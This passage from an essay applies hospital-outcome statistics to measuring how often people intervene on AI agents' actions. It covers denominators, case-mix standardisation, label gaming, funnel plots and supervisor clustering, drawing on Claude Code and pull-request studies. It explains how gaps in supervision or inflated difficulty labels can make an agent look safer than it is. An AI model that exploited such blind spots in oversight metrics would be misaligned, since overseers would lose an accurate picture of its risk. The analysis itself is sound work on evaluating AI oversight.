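| Nothing else | 100 | 80% | 4.1 |
| Sessions became shorter | 60 | 80% | 6.9 |
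| Sessions became longer | 200 | 80% | 2.1 |
| Staff watched less | 100 | 40% | 8.3 |
| Sessions became longer and staff watched less | 200 | 40% | 4.1 |

The same published fall could reflect either a drop of more than two-thirds or a rise of more than a fifth in the rate per watched action. Session length in minutes also matters, because if the agent takes the same actions in half the time, people have less time to read each one, even though the recorded count of watched actions may stay the same.

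Shorter sessions are probably not the explanation. The website OwnYourAI reproduces part of an Anthropic study of 200,000 staff transcripts from February and August 2025. Over those six months, the average length of a transcript's longest unbroken run of tool calls rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns fell. If that continued into the autumn, staff were giving the agent longer stretches of work and probably watching a smaller share of it, as in the last row. But the longest run doesn't measure the total number of actions, and the trend may not have continued. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of actions per session and the share that ran without a person's approval.

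### When an intervention ends the task

Some interventions stop the agent for good, so no more can follow. Others, such as a refusal with a comment in Claude Code, let the agent continue, and people may intervene again.

Two hypothetical deployments have identical agents and supervisors. Each task takes 50 actions to complete, and supervisors object to 2 percent of actions at random. In the first deployment, the agent accepts each correction and continues, so tasks average one intervention. In the second, any intervention ends the task, so about 36 percent of tasks finish without one and the other 64 percent have exactly one, an average of 0.64. The second deployment looks safer when interventions are counted per task, even though its supervisors object to the same share of actions.

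The rate per action is 2 percent in both deployments. Tasks in the second last only 32 actions on average, and the denominator excludes actions the agent never proposed. Farr's method treats deaths the same way, since a patient who dies stops adding patient-time. This works only if the operator counts the actions the agent proposed, including the refused one, rather than the actions it had planned.

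Even the rate per action can be misleading if the riskiest actions come at the end of a task. A coding agent might spend 45 actions reading and editing files and the last five putting the new code into production. If users stop many tasks early because they dislike the edits, the agent reaches production less often, and the record contains fewer of the actions most likely to need stopping.

Users also differ in how readily they give up. Anthropic found that when sessions ran into trouble, 19 percent of those with apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. A deployment with many novices could therefore have fewer actions after the first sign of trouble. If a user stops a task and restarts it in a new session, there is one intervention in two sessions instead of one, which halves the rate per session.

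### Several agents under one supervisor

One person can now run several agents at once, and a single agent can hand parts of its work to subagents. In a hypothetical hour, a supervisor runs five agents that take 100 actions each, and intervenes five times. The rate is five interventions per hour of the supervisor's time, one per hour of agent time, or 1 percent of actions. If the supervisor could follow only one agent at a time, and so saw only 100 of the 500 actions, the rate is 5 percent of watched actions. An operator that moved from one agent to five without changing how it counts could report a large rise or a large fall, depending on what it divides by.

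Hospitals have this problem when a patient has more than one central line. Under the standard method, a patient with three lines adds only one line day per day. In *Impact of multiple concurrent central lines on central-line–associated bloodstream infection rates*, Couk, Chernetsky Tejedor and colleagues (2019) recalculated the infection rates at two hospitals by counting every line. The rate in intensive care fell from 1.95 to 1.47 infections per 1,000 line days, and the rate on other wards fell from 1.30 to 1.22. The intensive care rate had been 50 percent higher than the rate on other wards under the standard method, and counting every line reduced that difference to about 20 percent.

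Neither count is clearly right. Each extra line is another route for infection, but patients with several lines also tended to be in intensive care and stay longer, and the researchers suggest that having several lines may be a sign of more severe illness. Similarly, how much risk extra agents add depends on what they do. Five agents editing five different projects create about five times as many opportunities for harm as one agent, while five agents reading the same file to answer one question add actions to the denominator but hardly any danger.

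Parallel work can also inflate the numerator. If a supervisor presses stop once and halts five agents, the log may contain five cancellations. Reviewers should count one intervention, since the supervisor made one decision, and record that it stopped five agents.

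## Adjust for differences in the work

Even when two deployments count the same acts and divide by the same unit, their intervention rates can differ because one agent gets harder work. Hospitals handle this problem with *standardisation*, which recalculates rates to remove differences due only to case mix. The invented figures for deployments E and F show how much this adjustment can matter.

| | Deployment E | Deployment F |
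|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Routine tasks with an intervention | 90 (1%) | 16 (0.8%) |
| Hard tasks | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Hard tasks with an intervention | 100 (10%) | 640 (8%) |
| Overall intervention rate | 1.9% | 6.56% |

People intervene less often in F than in E on both kinds of task, but F's overall rate is more than three times as high because four-fifths of its tasks are hard, compared with a tenth of E's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

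Real agents also get different work. Many coding agents deliver their work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests that five agents had submitted to open-source projects. Maintainers rejected 18 percent of documentation changes but 34 percent of new features. That 16-percentage-point gap is as large as the one between the agents with the lowest and highest overall rejection rates, OpenAI's Codex (22 percent) and Cognition's Devin (38 percent). Such rejections are mostly evidence about code quality, not safety, but differences in the work would also distort comparisons of refusals of risky actions.

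### Give both deployments the same mix of tasks

*Direct standardisation* estimates what each deployment's rate would be if they all did the same mix of tasks. The analyst chooses a mix, called the standard, multiplies each deployment's rate in each class of task by that class's share of the standard, and adds the results:

$$R_{\text{direct}} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here r<sub>k</sub> is the deployment's own intervention rate in class k, and w<sub>k</sub> is the share of the standard in that class. The shares add up to 1 and are the same for every deployment.

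If the standard mix is half routine and half hard tasks, E's rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, and F's is 0.5 × 0.8% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.4%. F's rate is now a fifth lower than E's, as it is within each class.

The rates of 5.5 and 4.4 percent depend on the chosen standard and were not observed in either deployment. If routine tasks made up nine-tenths of the standard, E's rate would be 1.9 percent and F's would be 1.52 percent. F's rate would still be a fifth lower than E's, because it is a fifth lower in both classes.

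When each deployment has the lower intervention rate in one class of task, the choice of standard can determine which has the lower overall rate. Suppose people intervened in 2 percent of F's routine tasks and 6 percent of its hard ones. F's overall rate would be lower than E's on the half-and-half standard (4.0 percent against 5.5) but higher on the standard with nine-tenths routine tasks (2.4 percent against 1.9). A buyer can use the mix of tasks it expects to give the agent as the standard, provided both operators publish their rates for each class.

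Rankings of real agents can also reverse in this way. Maintainers rejected Devin's pull requests far more often than Codex's overall, but for pull requests that dealt with software tests, they rejected 35 percent of Devin's and 40 percent of Codex's. That difference could be due to chance. Only six of the 64 comparisons that Pinna and colleagues made within a task type passed their strict test of significance, and none of the six concerned software tests.

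Standardising may not change how the agents rank. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that Codex had the highest acceptance rates for most types of task, so it would probably come first on most standards. In Pinna and colleagues' data, unusually large shares of GitHub Copilot's work were bug fixes (42 percent) and of Claude Code's were new features (53 percent). But maintainers accepted about 66 percent of both types of work, so this contrast explains little of the difference between the two agents' acceptance rates.

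F's lower adjusted rate does not show that its agent is safer than E's, because F's supervisors may miss more problems. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* describes a similar mistake in medicine, the "case-mix adjustment fallacy", in which people attribute any difference that remains after adjustment to the quality of care.

### Why observed-to-expected ratios cannot rank deployments

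Direct standardisation requires a reliable rate for every class of task in every deployment. Hospitals treat too many kinds of patient for this, so they usually rely on *indirect standardisation*. The analyst takes reference rates, typically averages over many hospitals, and applies them to each hospital's own patients to get an expected number of deaths. For agents, the resulting observed-to-expected ratio would be:

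$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}} = \frac{\sum_k n_k\, r_k}{\sum_k n_k\, q_k}$$

Here n<sub>k</sub> is the number of tasks the deployment did in class k, r<sub>k</sub> is its rate in that class, and q<sub>k</sub> is the reference rate.

Deployments G and H are also invented. In each, people intervene in 2 percent of routine tasks and 5 percent of hard ones. The reference rates are 1 percent and 5 percent.

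| | Deployment G | Deployment H |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Hard tasks | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Interventions observed | 230 | 470 |
| Interventions expected | 140 | 460 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.64 | 1.02 |

Deployments G and H both have twice the reference rate of interventions on routine tasks and exactly the reference rate on hard ones. Yet G appears to have 64 percent more interventions than expected, while H appears to be about average. This is because the ratio of actual to expected interventions averages the results for the two kinds of task, weighted by each kind's share of the deployment's expected interventions. Routine tasks account for 90 of the 140 interventions expected in G but only 10 of the 460 expected in H, so H's excess on routine tasks hardly affects its ratio.

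The ratio can even put two deployments in the wrong order. If H's rates rose to 2.1 percent on routine tasks and 5.2 percent on hard ones, they would be higher than G's in both classes, but H's ratio would be only 1.06. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, listed five properties that a fair measure of hospital deaths should have and proved that the ratio lacks at least three. One of the missing properties is that a hospital with lower death rates for every kind of patient should always get the better score.

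Roessler and colleagues trace awareness of this weakness to Udny Yule, who warned in 1934 that indirect standardisation was safe only for comparing two populations at a time. G's ratio of 1.64 is a fair comparison of G with the reference deployments on G's own tasks, and H's ratio is a fair comparison on H's tasks. The two ratios are comparable with each other if each deployment's rates differ from the reference rates by a constant multiple across all classes, for example if they are 20 percent higher on both routine and hard tasks.

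For hospitals, the practical effect may be small. In *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) constructed an example in which two hospitals with identical death rates scored 136 and 61, on a scale where 100 means as many deaths as expected. But when they adjusted data from 61 Dutch hospitals to give each the average share of urgent admissions, no hospital's ratio changed by more than 5.5 percent, and the top five and bottom five hospitals stayed the same. These hospitals were fairly alike, though, with urgent admissions making up 38 to 76 percent of the total at each hospital and 60 to 68 percent at half of them. Agent deployments can differ as much as G and H do, because an operator can use an agent only for password resets.

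The reference rates also depend on which deployments the analyst pools. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests, and Codex submitted 65 percent of them. Maintainers merged 84 percent of documentation changes across all the agents, but 75 percent of Claude Code's, 71 percent of Devin's and 61 percent of Copilot's. If an analyst used the pooled rate as the reference, all three agents would fall below it, mainly because it largely reflects Codex's record. Giving each agent equal weight in the average would help, as would taking the reference from a separate set of deployments.

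### Adjust for the task, not for what happened during it

*Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance* (Würdemann, Elfrink and colleagues, 2022) adjusts only for patient characteristics that the hospital's care cannot influence, such as age. The equivalent for agents is to adjust for what was true of the task before the agent started.

| Feature | Adjust for it? | Why |
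|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Yes | Fixing a bug and answering a complaint give people different reasons to intervene |
| Stakes | Yes | People may step in sooner when a mistake could cost more |
| Reversibility | Yes | A user may let a poor draft through but not a wrong bank transfer |
| Tool access | Yes, but publish the unadjusted rate too | An agent that can only read files gives people little to stop |
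| The agent's own mistakes | No | They are part of what the comparison should reveal |
| Supervision | No, report it separately | Adjusting for it would excuse operators who do not watch |

Tool access is the least clear-cut of these. A buyer choosing between two agents should adjust for the tools each one had. But if the buyer is choosing between two complete services, the adjustment would remove any credit an operator may deserve for giving its agent fewer permissions.

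Adjusting for the agent's mistakes can make a worse agent look as good as a better one. Suppose two agents do the same tasks, and one gets into trouble in 10 percent of them and the other in 30 percent. In both deployments, people intervene in 20 percent of the troubled tasks and 1 percent of the rest, so the intervention rates are 2.9 and 6.7 percent. If an analyst treats "troubled" as a type of task and standardises for it, the two rates become equal. Adjusting for session length or the number of retries causes a milder form of this problem, since an agent that gets into trouble takes more steps.

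Supervision is harder to separate from the work, because people supervise easy and hard tasks differently. Anthropic estimated that humans were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, though the true gap may be larger or smaller because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The company suggests the gap exists because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

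Reference rates for complex tasks would then reflect this lighter supervision. Suppose that on complex tasks, people intervene in 5 percent of the tool calls they are involved in and in none of the others. If people are involved in 67 percent of calls, the reference rate is 3.35 percent. An operator with an equally good agent that kept people involved in 87 percent of calls would have a rate of 4.35 percent. That is 30 percent more interventions than expected, so the operator's extra care would look like a fault in the agent.

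It is better to divide interventions by watched exposure within each class of task than to add supervision to the list of adjustments. With that adjustment, an operator that left its hard tasks unwatched would have few expected interventions as well as few observed ones, so its ratio would look normal. It is also better to publish the catch rate and false-alarm rate for each class alongside the result.

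Public data rarely allow this adjustment. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 4.94 reviews and Codex's 1.39, and maintainers rejected more of Copilot's. Pinna and colleagues could not tell whether closer review led to more rejections or whether difficult changes led to both more reviews and more rejections.

### When the same label means different things

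Adjustment can make a comparison less fair if a label means different things in different places. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, illustrate this with two imaginary hospitals that have identical patients and identical care. Each admits 7,000 patients, of whom 1,500 die. The first hospital records its patients' coexisting illnesses correctly, so its expected number of deaths is also 1,500 and it scores 100. The second leaves many of these illnesses out of its records, which makes its patients look healthier than they are. Its expected number of deaths falls to 743 and its score rises to 202. Comparing the raw numbers of deaths would have correctly rated the two hospitals as equal.

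The *constant risk fallacy* is the assumption that a label means the same risk everywhere. It can mislead even when every record is accurate. If hospitals are compared by their ratio of actual to expected deaths, each emergency patient raises the expected number, because emergency patients are usually very ill. A hospital that also admits people with minor problems as emergencies will then have too high an expected number, and its ratio will look better than it should.

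Mohammed and colleagues found signs of both problems in four English hospitals. The hospital with the lowest published ratio, 88, recorded the most diagnoses per patient, although its patients did not otherwise seem sicker. As the hospitals recorded more diagnoses over the next two years, the measure of other illnesses predicted deaths more consistently across the four. The share of emergency patients who went home the same day ranged from about 10 percent at one hospital to 20 percent at another. Four hospitals are too few to show how wrong the national rankings were, but these differences came from ordinary admission and record-keeping habits that other hospitals probably share.

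The same thing can happen to intervention rates if each company decides for itself which of its agent's tasks are hard. The next table shows three invented deployments that are identical except for how their tasks are labeled. Each has 5,000 routine tasks with an intervention rate of 1 percent and 5,000 hard tasks with a rate of 5 percent, for a total of 300 interventions. The reference rates are also 1 and 5 percent.

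| How the company labels its tasks | Tasks labelled hard | Expected interventions | Observed-to-expected ratio | Rate on a half-and-half standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 5,000 | 300 | 1.00 | 3.0% |
| Half of the hard tasks as routine | 2,500 | 200 | 1.50 | 3.7% |
| Half of the routine tasks as hard | 7,500 | 400 | 0.75 | 2.3% |

The second company's ratio is twice the third's, and direct standardisation does not remove the error. The error can occur without any company cheating, though a company that knew how the calculation worked would have a reason to call more of its tasks hard.

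A single AI model could label the tasks in every deployment using the same definition. But it would have more evidence for some deployments than others if one company's users describe every risk in detail and another's write two lines. If the model reads the whole session, it may also rate a task as complex because the agent had difficulty with it, and so count the agent's mistakes as part of the task. Anthropic gave Claude the conversation history for each tool call. That is reasonable for describing how people use agents, but a comparison between agents needs labels based only on the original request and the tools available at the start.

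Mohammed and colleagues suggest finding unreliable labels by asking whether a patient's record would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. The patient's age would not change, but whether they counted as an emergency might. An auditor could apply this test to agents by giving the same hundred task descriptions to both companies' labellers and counting the disagreements. The labellers would probably agree more often on whether the agent can change the production database than on whether the task is hard.

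Analysts can also test statistically whether a label predicts interventions equally well in every deployment. If "hard" tasks have ten times the intervention rate of routine tasks in one deployment but only twice the rate in another, the label may not mean the same thing in both. It may also be that one agent is worse at hard tasks, or that its supervisors watch those tasks more closely. Mohammed and colleagues say that no statistical method can tell such explanations apart, so someone has to investigate.

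Even the unit that receives the label can vary. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* (van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner, 2011) linked 418,566 admissions to 240,662 patients at six Dutch hospitals. The hospital with the best ratio of actual to expected deaths readmitted patients twice as often, on average, as the one with the worst. Patients admitted only once had 27 percent more deaths than expected, while those admitted more than 20 times had 65 percent fewer. Part of that difference arises because a patient admitted many times must have survived every admission before the last. Still, a hospital that spreads a treatment over many short stays adds more to its expected deaths than one that uses a single long stay. An operator whose users split a difficult repair into ten small requests could benefit in the same way, because each request would add to the operator's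 expected interventions.

### How much the results depend on the method

Massachusetts once considered publishing a single adjusted death rate for each hospital. To test the idea, it gave four commercial vendors the same records of 2.5 million hospital stays and had each apply its own method. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (Shahian et al., 2010) compared the results. Under one method, 28 hospitals had more deaths than expected in 2006. Twelve of them had fewer deaths than expected under at least one of the other methods.

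Much of the disagreement may have come from decisions about which patients to include. One method used 95 percent of the hospital stays and another only 28 percent. But the methods' predictions of death also differed for individual patients. The correlation between any two methods' predictions ranged from 0.46 to 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The researchers could not say which vendor was right. One of them, Iezzoni, told Harvard Medical School that they had no objective measure of hospital quality to check the vendors' results against. They advised the state not to use any of the four.

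A coding agent's measured acceptance rate can depend heavily on which pull requests a study counts. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* and a study by Pinna and colleagues started from the same 33,596 pull requests. In the full set, maintainers merged 61 percent of Copilot's documentation changes. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests, from projects with certain licences, that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. In that smaller set, every agent's acceptance rate for documentation was above 79 percent. Copilot's share of rejected or unmerged documentation changes therefore fell from 39 percent to less than 21 percent. Both choices are reasonable, but a buyer could not fairly compare Copilot with Devin by taking one agent's figure from each study.

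Adjustment also changes which hospitals stand out. Würdemann and colleagues studied 39,374 patients with broken hips at 64 Dutch hospitals. Before adjustment, nine hospitals had significantly more deaths within 30 days than average. After adjustment, eight had significantly more than expected, and only three of those were among the original nine.

The second list is probably fairer, since the hospitals' patients differed greatly. The share aged 80 or older was 26 percent at one hospital and 72 percent at another. But some of the adjustments relied on doubtful records. Hospitals had recorded osteoporosis in anywhere from none to 57 percent of their patients, and in the adjusted results those with the disease were less likely to die. Würdemann and colleagues suspect that hospitals with good care also kept better records, so the adjustment may have wrongly attributed some of the effect of that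 care to the patients' characteristics. Hospitals close to the cut-off can also move on or off such a list by chance.

A comparison of deployments should therefore include the unadjusted rates, the rates for each class of task, and the results of several reasonable adjustments. If F has a lower rate than E under all of them, the order is fairly secure. If the order depends on whether the analyst counts abandoned tasks or uses three levels of difficulty instead of two, there is no basis for ranking them.

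### Compare only the work that both deployments do

No adjustment can supply results for tasks that an agent never did. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, give an example with two hospitals and a standard patient mix of 25 percent children, 50 percent adults and 25 percent elderly people. The first hospital's death rates are 20 percent for children, 10 percent for adults and 20 percent for the elderly. The second hospital treats no children, and its death rates for adults and the elderly are a fifth higher, at 12 and 24 percent. Yet simple direct standardisation gives the second hospital an overall rate of 12 percent, a fifth lower than the first hospital's 15 percent, because the missing children add nothing to its total.

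If the analyst rescales the second hospital's weights to add up to 1 again, its rate becomes 16 percent, only 7 percent worse than the first hospital's. The full difference of a fifth appears only if the analyst leaves children out for both hospitals, which gives rates of 13.3 and 16 percent. That comparison is fair, but it applies only to adults and the elderly.

A statistical model can hide the same gap. Suppose E had handled no hard tasks. If hard tasks have five times the intervention rate of routine ones in the reference deployments, a model might multiply E's 1 percent rate on routine tasks by five and predict 5 percent for hard tasks. In the original example, E's rate on hard tasks was 10 percent. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that any claim about a deployed AI system includes the conditions in which it has worked, so extending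 the claim to other conditions requires new evidence.

Nicholl and colleagues propose a way to handle small gaps. They use a model to predict each patient's risk of death, sort patients into about ten groups by predicted risk, and apply direct standardisation to those groups, so two very different patients can share a group. The researchers tried this on 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital had some combinations with no patients. The results changed considerably for some hospitals. Two of the eight that did worst under ordinary direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under the new method.

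For agents, the model would predict the chance that a person intervenes in a task. It would have to learn from past interventions, so it would predict a low chance for dangerous tasks that nobody had watched. Grouping tasks by stakes and reversibility is cruder but avoids this flaw.

Jeffrey Silber of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues use a more direct method called *template matching*. Silber told Knowledge at Wharton, the university's business publication, that they drew up a template of 300 surgical patients and searched each of 217 hospitals for 300 patients who closely resembled them. He calls this a "fair exam" for the hospitals. The hospitals' results still differed greatly, which is stronger evidence of real differences between them than a gap in raw death rates would be.

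To use this method for agents, an auditor could draw up a template of 300 tasks, each described by its type, stakes, reversibility and tools. The auditor would look for 300 similar tasks in each deployment's logs and compare how often people intervened in them. E and F both have enough routine and hard tasks for this. Operators could inspect the matched tasks and object to poor matches, which is harder with the output of a statistical model. But the method balances only what the logs record. If E's supervisors pay closer attention than F's, matching the tasks will not correct for that.

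Template matching fails when the hospitals are too different. *Developing a template matching algorithm for benchmarking hospital performance* (Molling, Vincent and colleagues, 2020) tried it on a year of admissions to 117 American hospitals for military veterans. The study included many kinds of illness, whereas Silber had looked only at surgery. The share of psychiatric and addiction cases ranged from 3 percent at one hospital to 71 percent at another. When the researchers matched on many characteristics at once, the program often found no solution. Using fewer characteristics produced better matches, but different versions of the matching ranked the hospitals differently.

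Molling and colleagues came to doubt that any method could rank such different hospitals fairly. They did not argue for going back to statistical models, pointing out that these produce a result for every hospital only by relying on guesses about how an average hospital would treat patients it seldom sees.

They instead used a separate template for each hospital, another of Silber's ideas. The analyst starts with one hospital's typical patients and finds similar patients at other hospitals, leaving out any hospital that has too few. *Assessing Hospital Surgical Quality* uses a related method for the 20 largest hospitals in Pennsylvania. At one of them, 54 percent of the patients had general surgery and 20 percent had orthopaedic surgery. At another, the figures were 31 and 48 percent, so each hospital needed its own comparison group. Because every hospital has a different template, the results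 can't be used to rank the hospitals. Similarly, an operator whose agent only resets passwords could compare its intervention rate with other operators' rates on password resets, but its agent could not be ranked against one that repairs databases.

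## Allow for chance before ranking anyone

Two deployments can do the same work under equally attentive supervisors and still have different intervention rates by luck. Luck matters most when there are few cases. Suppose a hospital treats five patients with heart failure, each with a 12 percent chance of dying within 30 days. The chance that nobody dies is 0.88<sup>5</sup>, or 53 percent. A single death makes the hospital's death rate 20 percent, so its record will look either perfect or much worse than 12 percent.

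According to Cardiovascular Business' report *ACC*, Sharon-Lise Normand of Harvard Medical School used this example at a cardiology conference to explain why neither raw death counts nor observed-to-expected ratios work for small hospitals. With 100 such patients, the chance of no deaths would be about 3 in a million, so a perfect record would be strong evidence of good care.

### What a record with no interventions shows

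If an agent does 300 tasks without an intervention, its true intervention rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. This follows from the *rule of three*, which says that if an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95 percent limit for its true rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 for p gives about 3/n. At a true rate of 1 percent, 300 tasks would pass without an intervention about 5 percent of the time.

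To show an intervention rate below 0.1 percent, a vendor would need about 3,000 tasks with no interventions. That result would put an upper bound on the intervention rate but not on the number of escaped errors.

### Funnel plots

A *funnel plot* shows how far a rate could stray from the average by chance. Each hospital or deployment is a point, with its rate on the vertical axis and its number of cases on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the average, and the limits on either side of it narrow as the number of cases grows. The statistician David Spiegelhalter described the method for hospitals in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2005). For a rate, the limits are:

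$$t \pm k\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{n}}$$

Here t is the average, n is the number of cases, and k is 1.96 for 95 percent limits or about 3 for 99.8 percent limits. If the average intervention rate is 2 percent, the 95 percent limits are 0.1 to 3.9 percent for a deployment with 200 tasks and 1.8 to 2.2 percent for one with 20,000. Chance could plausibly produce a rate of 3 percent in the small deployment but would be very unlikely to do so in the large one.

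The formula is approximate for small counts. A deployment with a true rate of 2 percent over 200 tasks exceeds the upper limit if it has eight or more interventions, which happens by chance about 5 percent of the time instead of the intended 2.5 percent. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) shows how to calculate exact limits.

Someone who checks many deployments will also find some outside the limits by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted changes in the rate of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, at 168 English hospital trusts. Sixteen fell outside the 95 percent limits, but about eight would have done so by chance alone. They also criticised HealthGrades, an American rating system that used 90 percent limits and gave its lowest rating to 10 to 15 percent of hospitals. Since 5 percent would fall that low by chance, between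 a third and a half of those ratings were probably false alarms.

The Dutch study of broken hips is more reassuring. The 64 hospitals had between 20 and 1,621 patients, and their 30-day death rates ranged from 0 to 10.8 percent. Some of that range is luck, because a hospital with 20 patients and the national death rate of 7 percent would have no deaths 23 percent of the time. But after Würdemann and colleagues adjusted for case mix, 14 hospitals were outside the 95 percent limits, compared with about three expected by chance. Most of those differences therefore need another explanation, such as the quality of care or the doubtful records used for the adjustment.

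Large deployments have the opposite problem, because their limits are so narrow that trivial differences cross them. Adjustment never removes every difference in the work, so Spiegelhalter proposed limits that stop narrowing, according to REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research. If the leftover differences give deployments' true rates a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the limits for 20,000 tasks would be about 1.0 to 3.0 percent. An allowance large enough to bring every deployment within the limits would include the dangerous ones, so an analyst has to set it carefully.

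### Why 20,000 tasks may count as 1,830

The limits of 1.8 to 2.2 percent assume that interventions in different tasks are independent. That is unlikely when the same supervisor handles many of the tasks. One supervisor may refuse anything unfamiliar while another approves almost everything, and a supervisor who catches fewer bad actions as a long session goes on may approve many in a row. After a few dozen tasks with one supervisor, further tasks provide more information about that person's habits than about the agent.

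Statisticians account for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering reduces the effective number of cases:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of tasks per supervisor, and ρ is the within-supervisor correlation. ρ is 0 if one supervisor's decisions are no more alike than those of different supervisors, and 1 if each supervisor makes the same decision on every task. With 200 tasks per supervisor and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. Dividing 20,000 by 10.95 gives about 1,830. The table shows how the limits change with the number of supervisors sharing the 20,000 tasks, again with an average rate of 2 percent and a correlation of 0.05.

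| Supervisors | Tasks each | Design effect | Effective number of tasks | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.95 | about 10,260 | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| 100 | 200 | 10.95 | about 1,830 | 1.4% to 2.6% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 100.95 | about 200 | 0.1% to 3.9% |

With ten supervisors, 20,000 tasks give no more information than 200 independent ones. Each supervisor's tasks count for at most 1/ρ independent tasks, which is 20 here, no matter how many that supervisor handles. Recruiting more supervisors therefore narrows the limits much more than collecting more tasks from the same people.

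The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a fairly large one for an event this rare. It implies that supervisors' intervention rates have a standard deviation of about three percentage points around the 2 percent average, so most supervisors would hardly ever intervene and a few would do so often. With a correlation of 0.01 and 200 tasks per supervisor, the 20,000 tasks would be equivalent to about 6,690 independent tasks, and the limits would be 1.7 to 2.3 percent. An operator can estimate the correlation from its own logs if they record who supervised each task.

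The wider limits matter to a buyer whose own staff will supervise the agent. An operator checking only whether its existing team's rate has changed can remove much of this uncertainty by comparing each supervisor with their own earlier record.

### Pulling small deployments towards the average

Hospital patients are clustered too, since those treated in the same place tend to have more similar outcomes. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a review that statistical societies organised for the US health insurance programme Medicare, recommends *hierarchical models* partly for this reason. Such a model assumes that hospitals' true death rates are spread around an average, and estimates how wide the spread is. It then moves each hospital's observed rate towards the average, and further if the hospital has fewer patients.

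In a simple version for agents, the correction works like adding the same number of imaginary tasks to every deployment's record, with interventions at the average rate. If that rate is 2 percent and the true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point across deployments, the correction adds 200 tasks with four interventions. It would add more tasks if the true rates differed less. The deployments in this table are invented.

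| Deployment | Tasks | Interventions | Observed rate | Estimated rate | Chance that the true rate is above 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 20 | 2 | 10% | 2.7% | 35% |
| K | 200 | 10 | 5% | 3.5% | 68% |
| L | 20,000 | 800 | 4% | 4.0% | over 99% |
| M | 200 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | under 1% |

J has the highest observed rate and L the third highest, but the model reverses the order of J, K and L. J had only two interventions, so one fewer would have halved its rate. L's 20,000 real tasks far outnumber the 200 imaginary ones, so its rate hardly changes. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* found the same pattern among centres that treat kidney failure, with the smallest centres generally moving most.

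This correction makes rankings steadier from year to year. In a ranking of raw rates, small deployments tend to fill both ends by luck, and different ones replace them the next year. A single lucky year also makes a poor baseline for targets. Taunton and Somerset, an English hospital trust, had 37 MRSA cases in one year and 23 in the next, and the regulator used the 23 as the baseline for the trust's later targets. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, and failed its target in three of the following four years. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend averaging several years to set a baseline, or pulling a single year's figure towards the average.

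The case for correction is clearest for the smallest hospitals. Ash and colleagues describe one that treated two heart attack patients, so its observed death rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. The national rate was about 16 percent, and they thought any hospital's true rate was very unlikely to fall outside 5 to 25 percent. An estimate near the national rate would almost certainly be closer to the truth than any of those three observed rates.

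### Can the average hide a dangerous deployment?

Critics told Medicare that its hierarchical model masked the performance of small hospitals. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) showed that the criticism had merit. The model pulled every hospital's estimate towards one national average, so it rated nearly all small hospitals as about average, and no single small hospital had enough patients to prove the rating wrong.

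George and colleagues therefore checked the small hospitals as a group. They took 1,302 heart attack patients from the fifth of hospitals that treated the fewest and matched each with five similar patients from the fifth that treated the most. They then compared actual death rates with the rates two models predicted from earlier data.

| | Small hospitals | Similar patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
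| Actual death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted, with one national average | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted, with an average that depends on hospital volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's approach predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points when the real gap was 8.5. Patients at small hospitals may have been sicker in ways the records missed, so worse care may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the model rated small hospitals as about average when their patients died much more often than it predicted. Pulling each hospital's estimate towards those of hospitals with similar volume nearly removed the error.

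Ash and colleagues had already replied to the critics that raw rates from small hospitals are mostly noise and that pulling them toward an average gives better estimates overall. They said Medicare should make it a top priority to consider different averages for different kinds of hospital, but they were wary of basing those averages on the number of patients. A good small hospital would get a worse estimate only because it was small, and a hospital might have few patients because its poor results had driven them away.

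An analyst could group deployments by features fixed in advance, such as whether the agent can change a production database. If deployments with that access have higher intervention rates, the analyst should not pull the estimate for a new one towards the average for agents that only read files.

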